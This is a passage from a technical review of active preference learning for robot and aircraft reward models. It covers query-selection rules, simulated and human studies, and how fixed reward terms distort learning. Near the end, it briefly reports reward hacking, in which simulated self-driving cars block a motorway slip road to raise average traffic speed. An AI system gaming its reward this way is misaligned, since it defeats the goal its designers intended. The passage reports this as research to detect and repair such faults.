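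This comparison probably overstates the distinctive effect of implausible states. Marten and colleagues averaged the random deletions over 100 draws, and that average will be close to the full-data result even if single draws are far from it. Each definition of implausibility gave only one deletion. If the effect is real, one possible cause is that people answer questions about strange states differently. Another is that their preferences contain interactions that a sum of separate weights can't express. Marten and colleagues advise against routinely removing implausible states and suggest telling respondents that real people have reported every state they will see.

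Robot designers could use that suggestion for some queries. Viewers have a reason to take a strange landing seriously if they know it comes from a real flight in a strong crosswind, but designers can't give them that assurance about a car that keeps crashing into the same vehicle.

### If reliability falls as options grow extreme

None of these experiments varied the strangeness of robot trajectories while holding the reward difference fixed, so the size of any effect on reward learning is unknown. A small model can still show what would be at stake. Take again the two equally likely weight vectors that favour opposite trajectories by a reward difference of s. In the standard model, the logit of the answer (the logarithm of the odds that the person picks the better option) is s itself. Now suppose that trajectories become harder to judge as they grow more extreme, so that the logit is

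s · exp(−s/4)

When s is small, the exponential is close to one, so the person behaves almost as in the standard model. As s becomes large, the exponential shrinks faster than s grows, so the person's answers get closer to guessing again.

| Reward difference s | Logit | Chance that the person picks the better option | Actual information (bits) | Information expected at constant reliability (bits) |
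|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.996 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The best question is now the one with a difference of 4, but a learner that assumes constant reliability still chooses the most extreme pair available. If that pair has a difference of 8, the learner's estimate of the information gain is 0.996 bits. The actual gain is 0.18 bits, less than it would get from a question with a difference of 2.

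The learner also updates far too strongly on the answer. Under its model, one reply at s = 8 makes the favoured weight vector about 3,000 times as likely as the other, when the correct factor is about 3. One person in four will pick the worse option here, and each time the learner assigns 99.97 per cent probability to the wrong weights. Mistakes of this kind in the response model can bias the learned reward as well as waste questions.

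If the learner used the true curve, maximizing ordinary information gain would select the difference of 4 without any separate preference for realism. Part of the argument for realistic queries is therefore an argument for a better response model. Such a model would favor realistic queries only to the extent that strange options make people's answers unreliable. It would still give a high score to a bizarre pair that everyone judges confidently and correctly.

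The decay rate in this example is an assumption, chosen to make the effect visible. If the 4 in the exponent were 20, a question with s = 8 would still yield 0.96 bits, and the problem would be negligible over this range. The example also makes strangeness depend on the reward difference, although two sensible landings may differ greatly in reward and two absurd ones may differ very little. A more general model would multiply s by a reliability that depends on how strange the trajectories look.

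Estimating that reliability would require an experiment that varies reward difference and plausibility separately. Researchers could first learn a person's weights from ordinary queries. They could then show pairs with matched reward differences, some made of trajectories that other viewers judged plausible and some of trajectories they judged implausible, and compare how often the answers agree with those weights. The existing software for easy questions doesn't make this comparison. Bıyık and colleagues learn a person's overall noise level together with the weights, but they use a single level for every query. Choice modellers have let the noise level vary between questions in a related case, where one option is better on nearly every attribute.

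Repeating some questions later in the session would provide a simple check. If a person picks the better option with probability p, independently each time, two answers to the same question agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At s = 8, constant reliability predicts agreement in 99.9 per cent of repeated pairs, and the falling curve predicts 62 per cent. Forty repeated pairs would be enough to distinguish the two. Repetition would not detect a viewer who misreads a strange trajectory in the same way both times, so the comparison with weights learned from ordinary queries is also necessary. But if the person's answers about wrecks don't fit the weights learned from normal driving, that comparison can't show whether the person was confused or the weighted sum doesn't describe what they care about when a crash is unavoidable.

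## Building queries from the best behaviour under competing rewards

Designers can avoid many baffling questions without modelling how people react to them, if a planner produces both options. Each option is then the best way to drive, or to land, under some reward that the person might hold. In their driving study, Katz and colleagues chose this approach because maximising information gain had led to queries like the crash-or-reverse one. The program repeats four steps:

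1. Draw a large sample of reward weights from the posterior.
2. Choose two weight vectors from the sample that are both probable and far apart.
3. Find the best trajectory for each.
4. Show the two trajectories and update the posterior on the answer.

The driving program finds a trajectory by running L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, from ten random starting points and keeping the best result, since a single run can stop at a local optimum.

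In the landing study, Katz and colleagues planned a policy for each weight vector instead of a single trajectory. A policy gives an action for every state. The program flies the two policies in a query from the same random starting states, and the expert compares the resulting sets of landings. A single landing would show little about whether a policy behaves realistically across the situations the model has to cover.

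### The pair-selection rule

In both studies, the program chooses the two sampled vectors that maximise

p(w_i) p(w_j) + μ‖w_i − w_j‖

Here p is the current probability density of a weight vector, and ‖w_i − w_j‖ is the straight-line distance between the vectors w_i and w_j. The product of their densities is large only if both vectors are probable. The parameter μ ≥ 0 sets how much distance counts.

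For the landing task with two features, suppose the sample contains four vectors: (0.8, 0.2) with a density of 0.9, (0.7, 0.3) with 1.0, (0.4, 0.6) with 0.6, and (0.1, 0.9) with 0.1. Three of the six possible pairs show the effect of μ.

| Pair | Product of densities | Distance | Score, μ = 0 | Score, μ = 1 | Score, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3) | 0.90 | 0.14 | **0.90** | 1.04 | 1.61 |
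| (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 | **1.11** | 3.37 |
| (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.08 | **5.04** |

At μ = 0, the program compares two nearly identical vectors, so the person sees two landings that hardly differ. At μ = 5, it picks the pair with the greatest contrast, even though one of the vectors is improbable.

The rule is a heuristic, and the balance between its density and distance terms can drift during a session. The driving study uses unnormalised densities, and each answer multiplies them by a probability below one. After thirty answers with a typical probability of 0.8, the product of two densities has shrunk by a factor of about 650,000. If μ stays fixed, the distance term then almost entirely determines the rule's choice. The landing study estimates the density from the sample. This estimate rises as the sampled vectors cluster, so the same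 μ has less effect over time. That study needed a large μ to learn quickly.

### Query by disagreement

The rule resembles an older method called query by disagreement. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, adapted it from query by committee, in which a learner requests a label only where two classifiers drawn from its posterior disagree. Their program picks a starting state, draws two policies from the posterior, and simulates a short run of each. If the runs differ by more than a threshold, it shows them to the expert. Otherwise it tries another state, and if no state passes, it uses the pair of runs that differed most. At the threshold, an expert who followed one of the two policies would pick the matching run about 95 per cent of the time.

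This version learns a policy directly, without a reward, so no planner improves the runs before the expert sees them. The designer can supply knowledge of the task through the choice of starting states, for example by excluding those in which a bicycle has already crashed.

Wilson and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts on four standard control problems. It clearly beat random pairs on two, driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart, where random pairs of policies often behaved almost identically. Random pairs did nearly as well on the other two, swinging up a jointed robot and balancing a bicycle. No policy can prevent a fall from most bicycle positions, so they started every run close to balance, where good and bad riding are easy to tell apart. A more selective method, which estimates how far each answer would shift the posterior, did slightly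 better on every problem except the bicycle but took about ten times as long to compute.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) adds planning to the same idea. Its program refits the model to randomly perturbed data and treats each fit as an approximate draw from the posterior. It then takes two draws and compares one run from the best policy under each.

### What planning guarantees

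Let ξ_i be the best available trajectory under w_i, and ξ_j the best under w_j. Then

w_i · [Φ(ξ_i) − Φ(ξ_j)] ≥ 0 and w_j · [Φ(ξ_j) − Φ(ξ_i)] ≥ 0

Unless there is a tie, a person with weights w_i therefore tends to choose ξ_i and a person with weights w_j tends to choose ξ_j, so the answer helps to distinguish the two sets of weights. If every weight is positive, no other available trajectory can score higher than either option on every feature. Neither option contains a pointless crash or swerve, because removing it would raise the reward.

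Planning also limits the tendency towards extreme trajectories, but its queries can yield less information. Suppose that smoothness and a slow touchdown trade off along a quarter circle, so that the best landing for any weights lies in the direction of those weights. Suppose also that the circle is scaled so that the candidate weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) produce landings whose rewards differ by 2. If both candidates are equally likely, the answer yields 0.47 bits. Once earlier answers have narrowed the candidates to (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), their best landings lie close together, so the reward difference falls to 0.06 and the yield to less than 0.001 bits. A free search could still yield about half a bit by making the trajectories more extreme.

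The loss matters less than it seems from these numbers, because the reward difference is also what the person would lose if the aircraft flew the best landing for the wrong candidate. When that difference is tiny, the remaining uncertainty hardly affects the landing. But this holds only for the situation on the screen. In a strong crosswind, the best landings for the same two candidates might be very different.

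A trajectory can be the best under some reward without being sensible. The distance term favours vectors that put nearly all their weight on one feature, and the best behaviour under such a reward can be strange. For example, a car rewarded only for staying away from another car may do best by backing away from it. In the driving study, one participant, user 13, chose a large number of trajectories that went backwards, so the planner must have offered them, probably for this reason.

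### Fifteen drivers

Katz and colleagues recruited 15 people with driving licences. Each answered 100 queries chosen by the pair-selection rule, then a standard set of 75 test queries. The test queries also compared optimised trajectories, but used random pairs of weight vectors.

The researchers tested whether a program could learn a feature that the designers had left out. They added the output of a small neural network to the four hand-coded features. The network's inputs were the car's lateral position, heading and speed, and its distance from the other car. For each driver, they trained it on 70 of the 100 answers and used the other 30 to select the best training runs.

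The extra feature improved predictions of the test answers by 2 to 21 per cent for every driver except user 3, whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best. With 75 test questions, the smallest gains amount to one or two answers. The learned features also made the drivers easier to tell apart. With the hand-coded features alone, the best trajectories were almost identical for all drivers except user 13. With the extra feature, the trajectories varied, and all except user 3's stayed on the road and avoided collisions.

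Both models learned from the same answers, so the comparison measures the value of the neural network's feature, not whether realistic queries work better than informative ones. Nobody in the study answered a full set of queries chosen for information gain. The answers people did give were at least consistent enough for a network to find a personal pattern in 70 of them. The test set was built from optimised trajectories, so it doesn't show how well the models would predict choices between bad drives.

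### Choosing pairs by the behaviour they produce

Weight vectors that are far apart can lead to the same behaviour. On an empty road, a car can keep its lane, speed and heading all at once, so almost any positive weights produce the same drive. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) measured this effect in the driving simulation with a second car on the road. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the resulting losses in reward clustered around a few values because many vectors shared nearly the same best drive.

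Their remedy is to replace distance with regret, the fraction of the best achievable reward that a person loses when the program acts on the wrong weights. Writing r(w_i, w_j) for what a person with weights w_j loses if the car drives the best trajectory for w_i, the program maximises

p(w_i) p(w_j) [r(w_i, w_j) + r(w_j, w_i)]

The rule needs no μ because it multiplies probability by regret instead of adding a distance. Two vectors with the same best trajectory score zero, however far apart they are.

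In simulation, Wilde and colleagues compared this regret rule with information gain over ten questions. On the standard driving task, information gain estimated the weights more accurately, but the two rules produced about equally good drives. On a version with more features, the regret rule brought three quarters of its runs close to the best possible drive by the eighth question, while information gain made little progress after the sixth. Regret questions were also easier for the simulated user, who picked the truly better option with an average probability of 0.94 on the standard task, compared with 0.84 for information gain.

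The two programs differed in where their trajectories came from as well as in how they scored them. The information-gain program normally chose from 500,000 pairs of random drives, while the regret program chose from pairs of 200 optimised drives. When the researchers gave the optimised drives to the information-gain program as well, its results on the driving tasks did not change. On a third task, in which a robot crossed a building with areas to seek or avoid, information gain did very poorly with random paths, so they gave both programs the same optimised paths. This improved information gain's results, but the regret rule still learned faster. Making the options easier to understand might bring a further benefit, but Wilde and colleagues ran no study with people to measure it.

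### Searching over environments as well as rewards

CRED combines optimised trajectories with information gain and also searches over environments. In the inner search, Tung and colleagues sample reward weights, keep a set pointing in very different directions, and plan the best trajectory for each. They then calculate the information gain of every pair of trajectories and keep the pair with the highest. The outer search repeats this in different environments. It chooses them by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries environments whose predicted score is high or uncertain.

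The designer decides what the outer search may change, such as the strength of the wind in a lunar-landing simulation, the position of the objects on a cluttered table that a robot carries coffee across, or the surface of the streets for a delivery robot. If a map has no grass on any sensible route, the search can add some so that the person's answer shows how much they mind the robot crossing it.

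Each task used ten simulated users with different preferences. Accuracy was the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. CRED reached 0.998 in lunar landing, 0.979 on the table and 0.906 in navigation. Removing either search lowered the final accuracy or slowed the learning. Choosing environments at random also did worse, except in navigation, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive with CRED.

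Those random trajectories did not have to reach the goal. A robot that can wander anywhere covers more combinations of path length and terrain than one that has to make its delivery, so its behaviour can be more informative to a program. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) found the same advantage in an earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, when they measured how far the learned behaviour fell short of the best possible reward in new grid-world environments.

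| Method | Shortfall in the grid world | Shortfall on street maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Optimised trajectories, fixed environment | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| Optimised trajectories, designed environments | 0.70% | 0.01% |

Optimised trajectories alone did no better than random ones. The large improvement came when the program could also design the environment.

### What 25 people made of the queries

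The later study tested three methods with 25 people. The first was CRED, and the second paired random trajectories in random environments. The third followed the best policy for the average of the current posterior, with some random deviations. Each participant tried all three methods and answered six questions per task, viewing the trajectories as arrows drawn over a picture of the scene.

| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Average-reward policy |
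|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

After correcting for multiple comparisons, Tung and colleagues found that CRED performed significantly better than both alternatives, except in accuracy on the table task, where its lead over random trajectories was not significant. They mention a few outliers on that task, possibly people who had not followed the instructions.

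Random trajectories performed about as well as CRED in simulated navigation, but worse when people had to judge them. People may find purposeful behaviour easier to judge than aimless behaviour, but the study can't isolate that cause because CRED also chose its environments for their information, while the competing method drew them at random. A well-chosen environment can make the difference between two routes obvious, whether or not the routes are realistic. Testing optimised trajectories in random environments with people would help separate the two effects, but the researchers tested that combination only in simulation. Purposeful behaviour may also not be enough to make queries easy to judge. The average-reward policy pursued a goal, apart from its random deviations, yet people found its queries harder to judge than CRED's, perhaps because the two options were often alike.

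The participants also followed instructions instead of expressing their own preferences. The researchers told them to keep the robot away from electronics on the table and off asphalt in the street, so that the true reward would be known. Following an instruction like this is easier than deciding how much one minds a longer walk.

### Planning time and planning errors

Every option requires the program to solve a planning problem. Solving the landing task twice took under 15 seconds per query on one processor, so 40 queries took about 15 minutes of the expert's time, including the answers. With ten weight vectors in each of twenty environments, CRED would need 200 plans for a single question, and in lunar landing each plan requires training a neural network by trial and error. Tung and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation and suggest evaluating environments in parallel.

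Planning before the session removes the wait. Wilde and colleagues prepared their 200 optimised drives in advance. But fewer of the prepared drives remain useful as the program learns. If the posterior has narrowed to a twentieth of the original weight space, only about ten of 200 evenly spread vectors remain probable, leaving 45 of the original 19,900 pairs.

Planners can also return poor trajectories. Wilde and colleagues found that L-BFGS sometimes did, so they compared each result with sampled trajectories and used a sampled one if it scored higher. The Bayesian update is still valid after a planning error because it uses the features of the trajectories shown to the user. But the two weight vectors are no longer guaranteed to predict different answers, and pointless swerves can reappear.

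### Features that the planner cannot see

A planner optimises the features exactly as the designer wrote them. If the designer forgets a feature, the planner can sacrifice the quality it would have measured for a small gain on another, as when the early landing model flew backwards. Katz and colleagues say that finding good features is difficult and that their method does not solve this problem.

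The neural network in the driving study only partly solves the problem. The program chose its questions using the hand-coded features alone, and the network learned its feature after the driver had answered them all, so no question was designed to test the learned feature. For future work, Katz and colleagues propose alternating between asking questions and learning features.

The reward formula can also include a feature that the scene lacks. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) note in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that their program can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment. CRED can add the missing feature if the simulator allows it, but the designer must already have thought of that feature.

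### When both options are good

A program that shows only the best behaviour under probable rewards may never show behaviour that everyone would reject. Mindermann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that books flights for a customer, Alice. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Of the flights on offer, a $7 non-stop daytime flight suits her best. Her choice of that flight doesn't reveal how she feels about overnight flights, so the program might later book one to save a dollar.

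Their solution is to ask about rewards that are known to be wrong. Of two candidate rewards that ignore stopovers, one selects a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice would take neither, but her choice between them shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Each flight is still the best under some reward, and Mindermann and colleagues expect such options to be easier to understand than random ones, though they tested this only on simulated users. The pair-selection rule would rarely select this question, since it favours probable rewards and Alice's dislike of stopovers is already known.

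In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 100 responses to each prompt. Their program drew two reward functions from its current probability distribution over rewards and compared the best response under each, a method called double Thompson sampling. With simulated human feedback, comparing these two high-scoring responses took fewer queries than choosing the pair with the most uncertain answer. One possible reason the researchers give is that selecting for information can waste queries on refining the estimated reward of responses already known to be poor.

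In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they used the same method to build training data. They collected responses from 30 language models of varying quality and had another language model judge the pairs. They then used the judgments to fine-tune a model and to train a separate reward model, and measured how much each improved on standard tests.

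| Responses compared | Gain of the fine-tuned model | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two chosen at random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain answer | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two that are probably among the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One probably among the best, one among the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |

Pairs of good responses did worse than random pairs on both measures. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the small difference in quality within each pair, which gives a weak and noisy signal.

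Different tests probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Dwaracherla and colleagues used the learned reward to pick the best of 100 responses from the same model that had written the queries, so that reward mainly had to rank good answers correctly. Melikidze and colleagues needed data that would teach a model to tell good answers from many kinds of bad ones.

The driving reward falls between these cases. Its hand-coded features already penalise collisions, so comparisons with a crash would add little. The neural network's feature has no such penalty built in and is trained only on pairs of optimised drives, so its value for a crash is an extrapolation that can mislead a planner searching for high reward.

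## Holding the known part of the task fixed

In the landing study, Katz and colleagues knew that the air taxi should land, so they wrote that into the reward as a fixed number and asked the expert only about how it should land.

Engineers test collision-avoidance systems in simulated airspace, which requires a realistic model of how each kind of aircraft flies, including how it lands. The model for manned aircraft came from nine months of American radar data with almost 400,000 encounters, but no such record existed for air taxis.

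The landing model describes the aircraft by its height, vertical speed, ground speed and previous action. Each takes one of a limited number of values, which gives 48,000 states. The action at each step is one of 16 combinations of vertical and horizontal acceleration. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, finds the best action in each state by repeatedly recalculating the state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The reward has five terms.

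| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Reward for landing | 10,000 |
| Penalty for flying backwards | 0.1 |
| Penalty for jerk (change in acceleration) | learned |
| Penalty for speed near the ground | learned |
| Penalty for acceleration | learned |

Below 50 feet, the near-ground feature is the aircraft's speed divided by its height, so the same speed is penalized more as the aircraft gets lower. Katz and colleagues cap this ratio at 1,000. Otherwise it would grow without limit as the height approached zero, and no fixed landing reward would be guaranteed to outweigh it.

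### Signs and scale

The three unknown terms are all penalties, so Katz and colleagues use negative features and allow only positive weights. They also require the weights to add up to one. The permitted weight vectors then form a triangle with one corner for each penalty, and the prior is uniform over it.

If every direction in three dimensions were equally likely, the sign constraint would rule out seven eighths of them, which provides three bits of information. The first section's query about two landings yields about an eighth of a bit, so the constraint replaces roughly 24 such queries.

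Because the reward includes a fixed term, making the learned weights add up to one determines how much the learned terms count relative to it. If the program learned every term, the constraint would only set the scale of the weights. One unit each of jerk, near-ground speed and acceleration together lower the reward by exactly 1 under any permitted weights, so the penalty for a step of backward flight is always a tenth of that, whatever the expert thinks of it. The sum also determines how consistent the expert's answers are assumed to be, since the logistic model predicts more random answers when rewards are smaller.

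### Two rules for choosing a query

Katz and colleagues compare two ways of picking the weight vectors whose best policies the expert will see. One is the pair-selection rule from the previous section, which favours vectors that are probable and far apart. The other, probabilistic Q-Eval, is meant to halve the remaining possibilities.

Q-Eval began as a way to rank products. *Method of ranking items using efficient queries*, a patent by Iyengar and Lee, describes a shopper who chooses between two printers at a time. As in the landing study, the weights are positive and add up to one. Each choice rules out the weights under which the rejected printer would have scored higher, and if every choice halves the remaining region, four choices leave a sixteenth of the original region. The patent also makes an early argument for realistic queries, which is that the method should show only real items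 because invented ones could give the shopper a false idea of what is available.

Ruling weights out for good only works if the answers are consistent. Katz and colleagues therefore replace the region with a sample from the posterior and choose a query in four steps:

1. Average the sampled weight vectors to find the centre.
2. For each pair of vectors, find the plane halfway between them and measure its distance from the centre.
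3. Keep a set number of pairs whose planes lie closest to the centre.
4. From these, choose the pair whose plane divides the sample most evenly.

Suppose there are only two features, and the sample contains four vectors whose weights on smoothness are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The pair 0.2 and 0.8 and the pair 0.4 and 0.6 both have their midpoint at the centre, 0.5, with two vectors on each side. The rule therefore scores them equally, although the first pair will usually produce landings that are much easier to tell apart.

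The adaptation also no longer guarantees that a choice identifies the correct side of the plane. In the printer example it does, because the plane separates the weights that favour one printer from those that favour the other. In the landing version, the plane depends only on the two weight vectors, while the expert's choice depends on the landings they produce. If both vectors lead to the same landing, the choice gives no information about the weights, even if the plane splits the sample evenly.

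### Results with a simulated expert

In these experiments, a program answered the queries instead of a human expert. It used one hidden weight vector and at first made no mistakes. The researchers measured progress by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the learned weights point in the same direction as the hidden ones. When only positive weights are allowed, this score can start high. For example, if the three hidden weights were equal, no permitted vector could score below 0.58.

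Katz and colleagues ran five trials at each of a range of values for μ, which sets how much distance counts in the pair-selection rule. Performance was poor at low values and improved with each increase until it levelled off at around μ = 500. For the landing problem, this value is so large that the rule starts by picking vectors that are very far apart. Before the first answer, the product of the two probability densities is about 4 (measured over two of the weights, since they determine the third), while a distance of only 0.1 adds 50 to the score.

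With μ at 500, both rules came close to the hidden weights after about 40 queries, and the pair-selection rule did so faster. Such a session takes roughly 15 minutes, and generating the queries can take ten of them, which leaves the expert about eight seconds per query to compare two sets of plotted landings.

The researchers then made the program give wrong answers at random, at three different rates. The middle column below gives the most an answer can reveal at each rate.

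| Wrong answers | Maximum information per answer (bits) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | Almost no loss of performance |
| 20% | 0.28 | Slower, but close to the hidden weights after about 40 queries |
| 30% | 0.12 | No longer approached the hidden weights |

Katz and colleagues consider this test conservative because a real expert would err mostly on nearly tied pairs. But the test leaves out persistent errors, such as an expert misreading the same kind of plot every time.

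A more serious limitation is that the simulated expert's hidden reward included the designers' own fixed terms, the bonus for landing and the penalty for flying backwards, so the experiments could not have exposed a mistake in either. The finished model also behaves slightly differently from the policies in the queries, which always take the best action. It chooses actions at random, with better actions more likely, to produce varied traffic. Katz and colleagues leave queries about randomised policies to future work.

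### How large the landing reward must be

Suppose the cheapest possible landing incurs total penalties of 30 under one candidate weight vector and 80 under another, while hovering costs nothing.

| Landing reward | Total for landing, first candidate | Total for landing, second candidate | Best policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | −30 | The first lands, the second hovers |
| 10,000 | 9,970 | 9,920 | Both land |

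If the reward for landing is set to 50, the expert has to choose between a policy that lands the aircraft and one that hovers. Any expert will pick the landing. Landing is worth 20 more than hovering under the first candidate and at least 30 less under the second, so the program all but rules out the second. That conclusion is wrong, because the expert may dislike jerk and speed exactly as strongly as the second candidate implies and simply value a landing at more than 50. If the reward is set to 10,000, both policies land, and the expert compares two styles of landing.

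A high reward can also cause problems if the planner discounts the future, giving less weight to later rewards. With a discount of 5 per cent per step, a landing 20 steps away is worth 3,585 of its 10,000 points, and landing one step sooner adds 189. That incentive could outweigh the learned penalties and make every candidate land quickly in much the same way. The query would then be realistic, but its two options would be nearly identical.

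### When the landing reward cancels out

If both aircraft land and the landing reward enters both totals equally, it disappears from the comparison:

R(A) − R(B) = [10,000 + w · Φ(A)] − [10,000 + w · Φ(B)] = w · [Φ(A) − Φ(B)]

The predicted answer is the same whether landing is worth 50, 10,000 or a million. The program can therefore learn about jerk and speed from the expert's answers without being affected by the arbitrary value chosen for landing, but it can't use those answers to test that value, however many it collects.

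Some ambiguity of this kind affects all learning from comparisons. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains unknown even after infinitely many comparisons of complete trajectories under the logistic model. These comparisons cannot determine the reward for events that can never happen from the permitted starting states. They also cannot detect potential shaping of the reward if it changes every trajectory's total reward by the same amount. Neither ambiguity affects which policy is best in that environment.

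Their result assumes that people compare every possible trajectory, including failures. Queries that contain only landings leave more of the reward ambiguous, which can affect behavior. Cutting the landing reward from 10,000 to 50 changes no comparison between two landings, but in the example above it makes the second candidate hover. A single comparison between landing and hovering would test the landing reward, because only the landing would receive it.

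Averaging reward over steps can stop the landing reward from cancelling. If one landing takes 20 steps and another takes 40, the landing reward adds 500 to the first average and 250 to the second. The response model then predicts that every expert will choose the shorter landing, whatever their weights. If the expert does choose it, the program learns almost nothing. Discounting has a similar effect when the two aircraft land at different times. The landing reward also doesn't cancel when one landing in a set of ten fails, because that set's average landing reward drops from 10,000 to 9,000.

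Katz and colleagues use average reward because their landings vary in length, and they further adjusted the features to preserve the trade-offs between penalties. Removing the shared landing reward before averaging is a simple precaution, but averages can still conflict with the planner. Suppose one landing has total penalties of 20 over 20 steps, and another has 30 over 40 steps. A planner that adds up penalties ranks the first higher, while a response model that averages them predicts that the expert will prefer the second. If the expert chooses the first, in agreement with the planner, that answer would push the weights in the wrong direction.

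The length of a trajectory can also give away information about the task. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used simulated tasks, some of which normally stop when the agent dies or falls over. The researchers found that this rule gave the program information about the goal even without a reward. They wanted it to learn from human feedback alone, so they made all runs the same length and replaced early endings with a penalty. A designer who wants to use prior knowledge may keep such a rule, but should count it as part of that knowledge.

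### A fixed term on one side of the comparison

The penalty for flying backwards often doesn't cancel out when two policies are compared, since one may fly backwards while the other doesn't. Any error in the size of the penalty then distorts the weights the program learns.

Suppose policy A flies backwards for four steps and has a total jerk of 3, while policy B never flies backwards and has a total jerk of 5, with everything else equal. The expert's weight on jerk is 0.5, and their penalty for flying backwards is 0.5 per step, five times the 0.1 that the designers assumed. The total penalty is 3.5 for A and 2.5 for B, so the expert will probably choose B.

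The program calculates A's advantage as 2w − 0.4, where w is the weight on jerk. It gives B a probability of 0.35 at the correct weight of 0.5, and 0.55 at a weight of 0.1. The expert's choice of B therefore multiplies the odds of the wrong weight against the correct one by about one and a half. The program can't raise the penalty for flying backwards, so it lowers its estimate of the weight on jerk instead. Further queries of this kind would increase the error.

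### Letting the answers correct the fixed part

Designers can instead treat the reward they write as a first guess and learn a correction to it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep the original reward unchanged and add the output of a neural network trained on comparisons. On two simulated robot tasks, training on the original reward alone reached a success rate of at most 60 per cent, while training on the corrected reward reached 100 per cent. The method also reached 100 per cent when the researchers reversed the sign of the original reward. The network receives that reward as an input, so it can learn that lower values are better.

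The correction is limited to values between −1 and 1, and Cao and colleagues rescale the original reward to a similar size. A landing reward of 10,000 left at full size would be too large for it to correct. The method also needs far more answers than the landing study did. On these tasks, a program usually answered up to 5,000 comparisons. In a smaller test, five volunteers answered 400. With 10 per cent wrong answers on a button-pressing task, the method succeeded in 98.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 16 per cent for a method without the original reward. With 15 per cent wrong answers, the method's success rate fell to 46 per cent. The landing model coped with 20 per cent wrong answers, perhaps because a program with only three weights to learn has less freedom to fit mistaken answers.

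*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a program that chooses queries to expose mistakes in the original reward. The program finds a policy that does well under the current reward and asks a person to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one copied from a few human demonstrations. If the person disagrees with the original reward's ranking, the program mainly lowers the reward for the rejected behaviour, and otherwise it changes the reward as little as possible.

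In one task, the original reward was the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars learned to block a motorway slip road so that nobody could join. Comparing this behaviour with ordinary driving reveals the fault in the reward. The method matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, though the answers to its queries were simulated from a known true reward.

For the air taxi, this method would ask the expert to compare landing with hovering, the same query that misled a program with a fixed reward of 50. If the program can correct the reward for hovering, it no longer has to treat the expert's answer as evidence about jerk. Whether an odd query is worth asking therefore depends on which parts of the reward the program is allowed to change.

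### Hard limits and discarded failures

A hard constraint removes trajectories regardless of their reward. A large bonus for landing can still be outweighed, and penalties above 10,000 would make the aircraft hover instead. If the aircraft must land within 60 seconds, the planner rejects any later landing, however large the penalties for landing on time. If a gust makes it impossible to land within the limit, the planner has no trajectory to return.

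People often state such limits before they know what is achievable. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, give the example of internal radiation treatment for cervical cancer, where a clinician might aim to cover more than 95 per cent of the tumour and accept no less than 90, while keeping the bladder's dose below a strict maximum. Their program treats the stated limits as imprecise reports of what the clinician wants, and lets the clinician revise one limit at a time after seeing some plans. It also searches slightly beyond a hard limit, in case exceeding it a little would bring a large improvement elsewhere.

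In a study where 21 online workers chose magazine covers rather than treatments, participants trusted this method more than ordinary comparisons but found it more demanding. When a follow-up experiment removed the search beyond the limits, people spent a larger share of their session looking for alternatives after a good option had already appeared. In a similar search for air taxis, the system might show the expert a smooth landing that takes 65 seconds and ask whether the 60-second limit is necessary.

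With a goal filter, the program plans as usual and then discards any trajectory that fails the task. This prevents the expert from seeing hovering aircraft, but it does not correct a landing reward that is too low. In the earlier example with a reward of 50, the filter would discard every hovering policy produced by the second candidate, so the expert would never see how an aircraft with those weights lands.

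Discarding failures is risky when the reward is flexible and has no fixed term to penalise them. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) tested a reward model that scores a robot's progress from video. A robot arm trained with this model succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts on average across three tasks. Adapting the model with examples that included failures raised the average to between 60 and 73.3 per cent, depending on the source of the failures. On a cup-stacking task, training with the unadapted model reduced success from 45 to 5 per cent, and the model gave about half the maximum score before any cup had moved.

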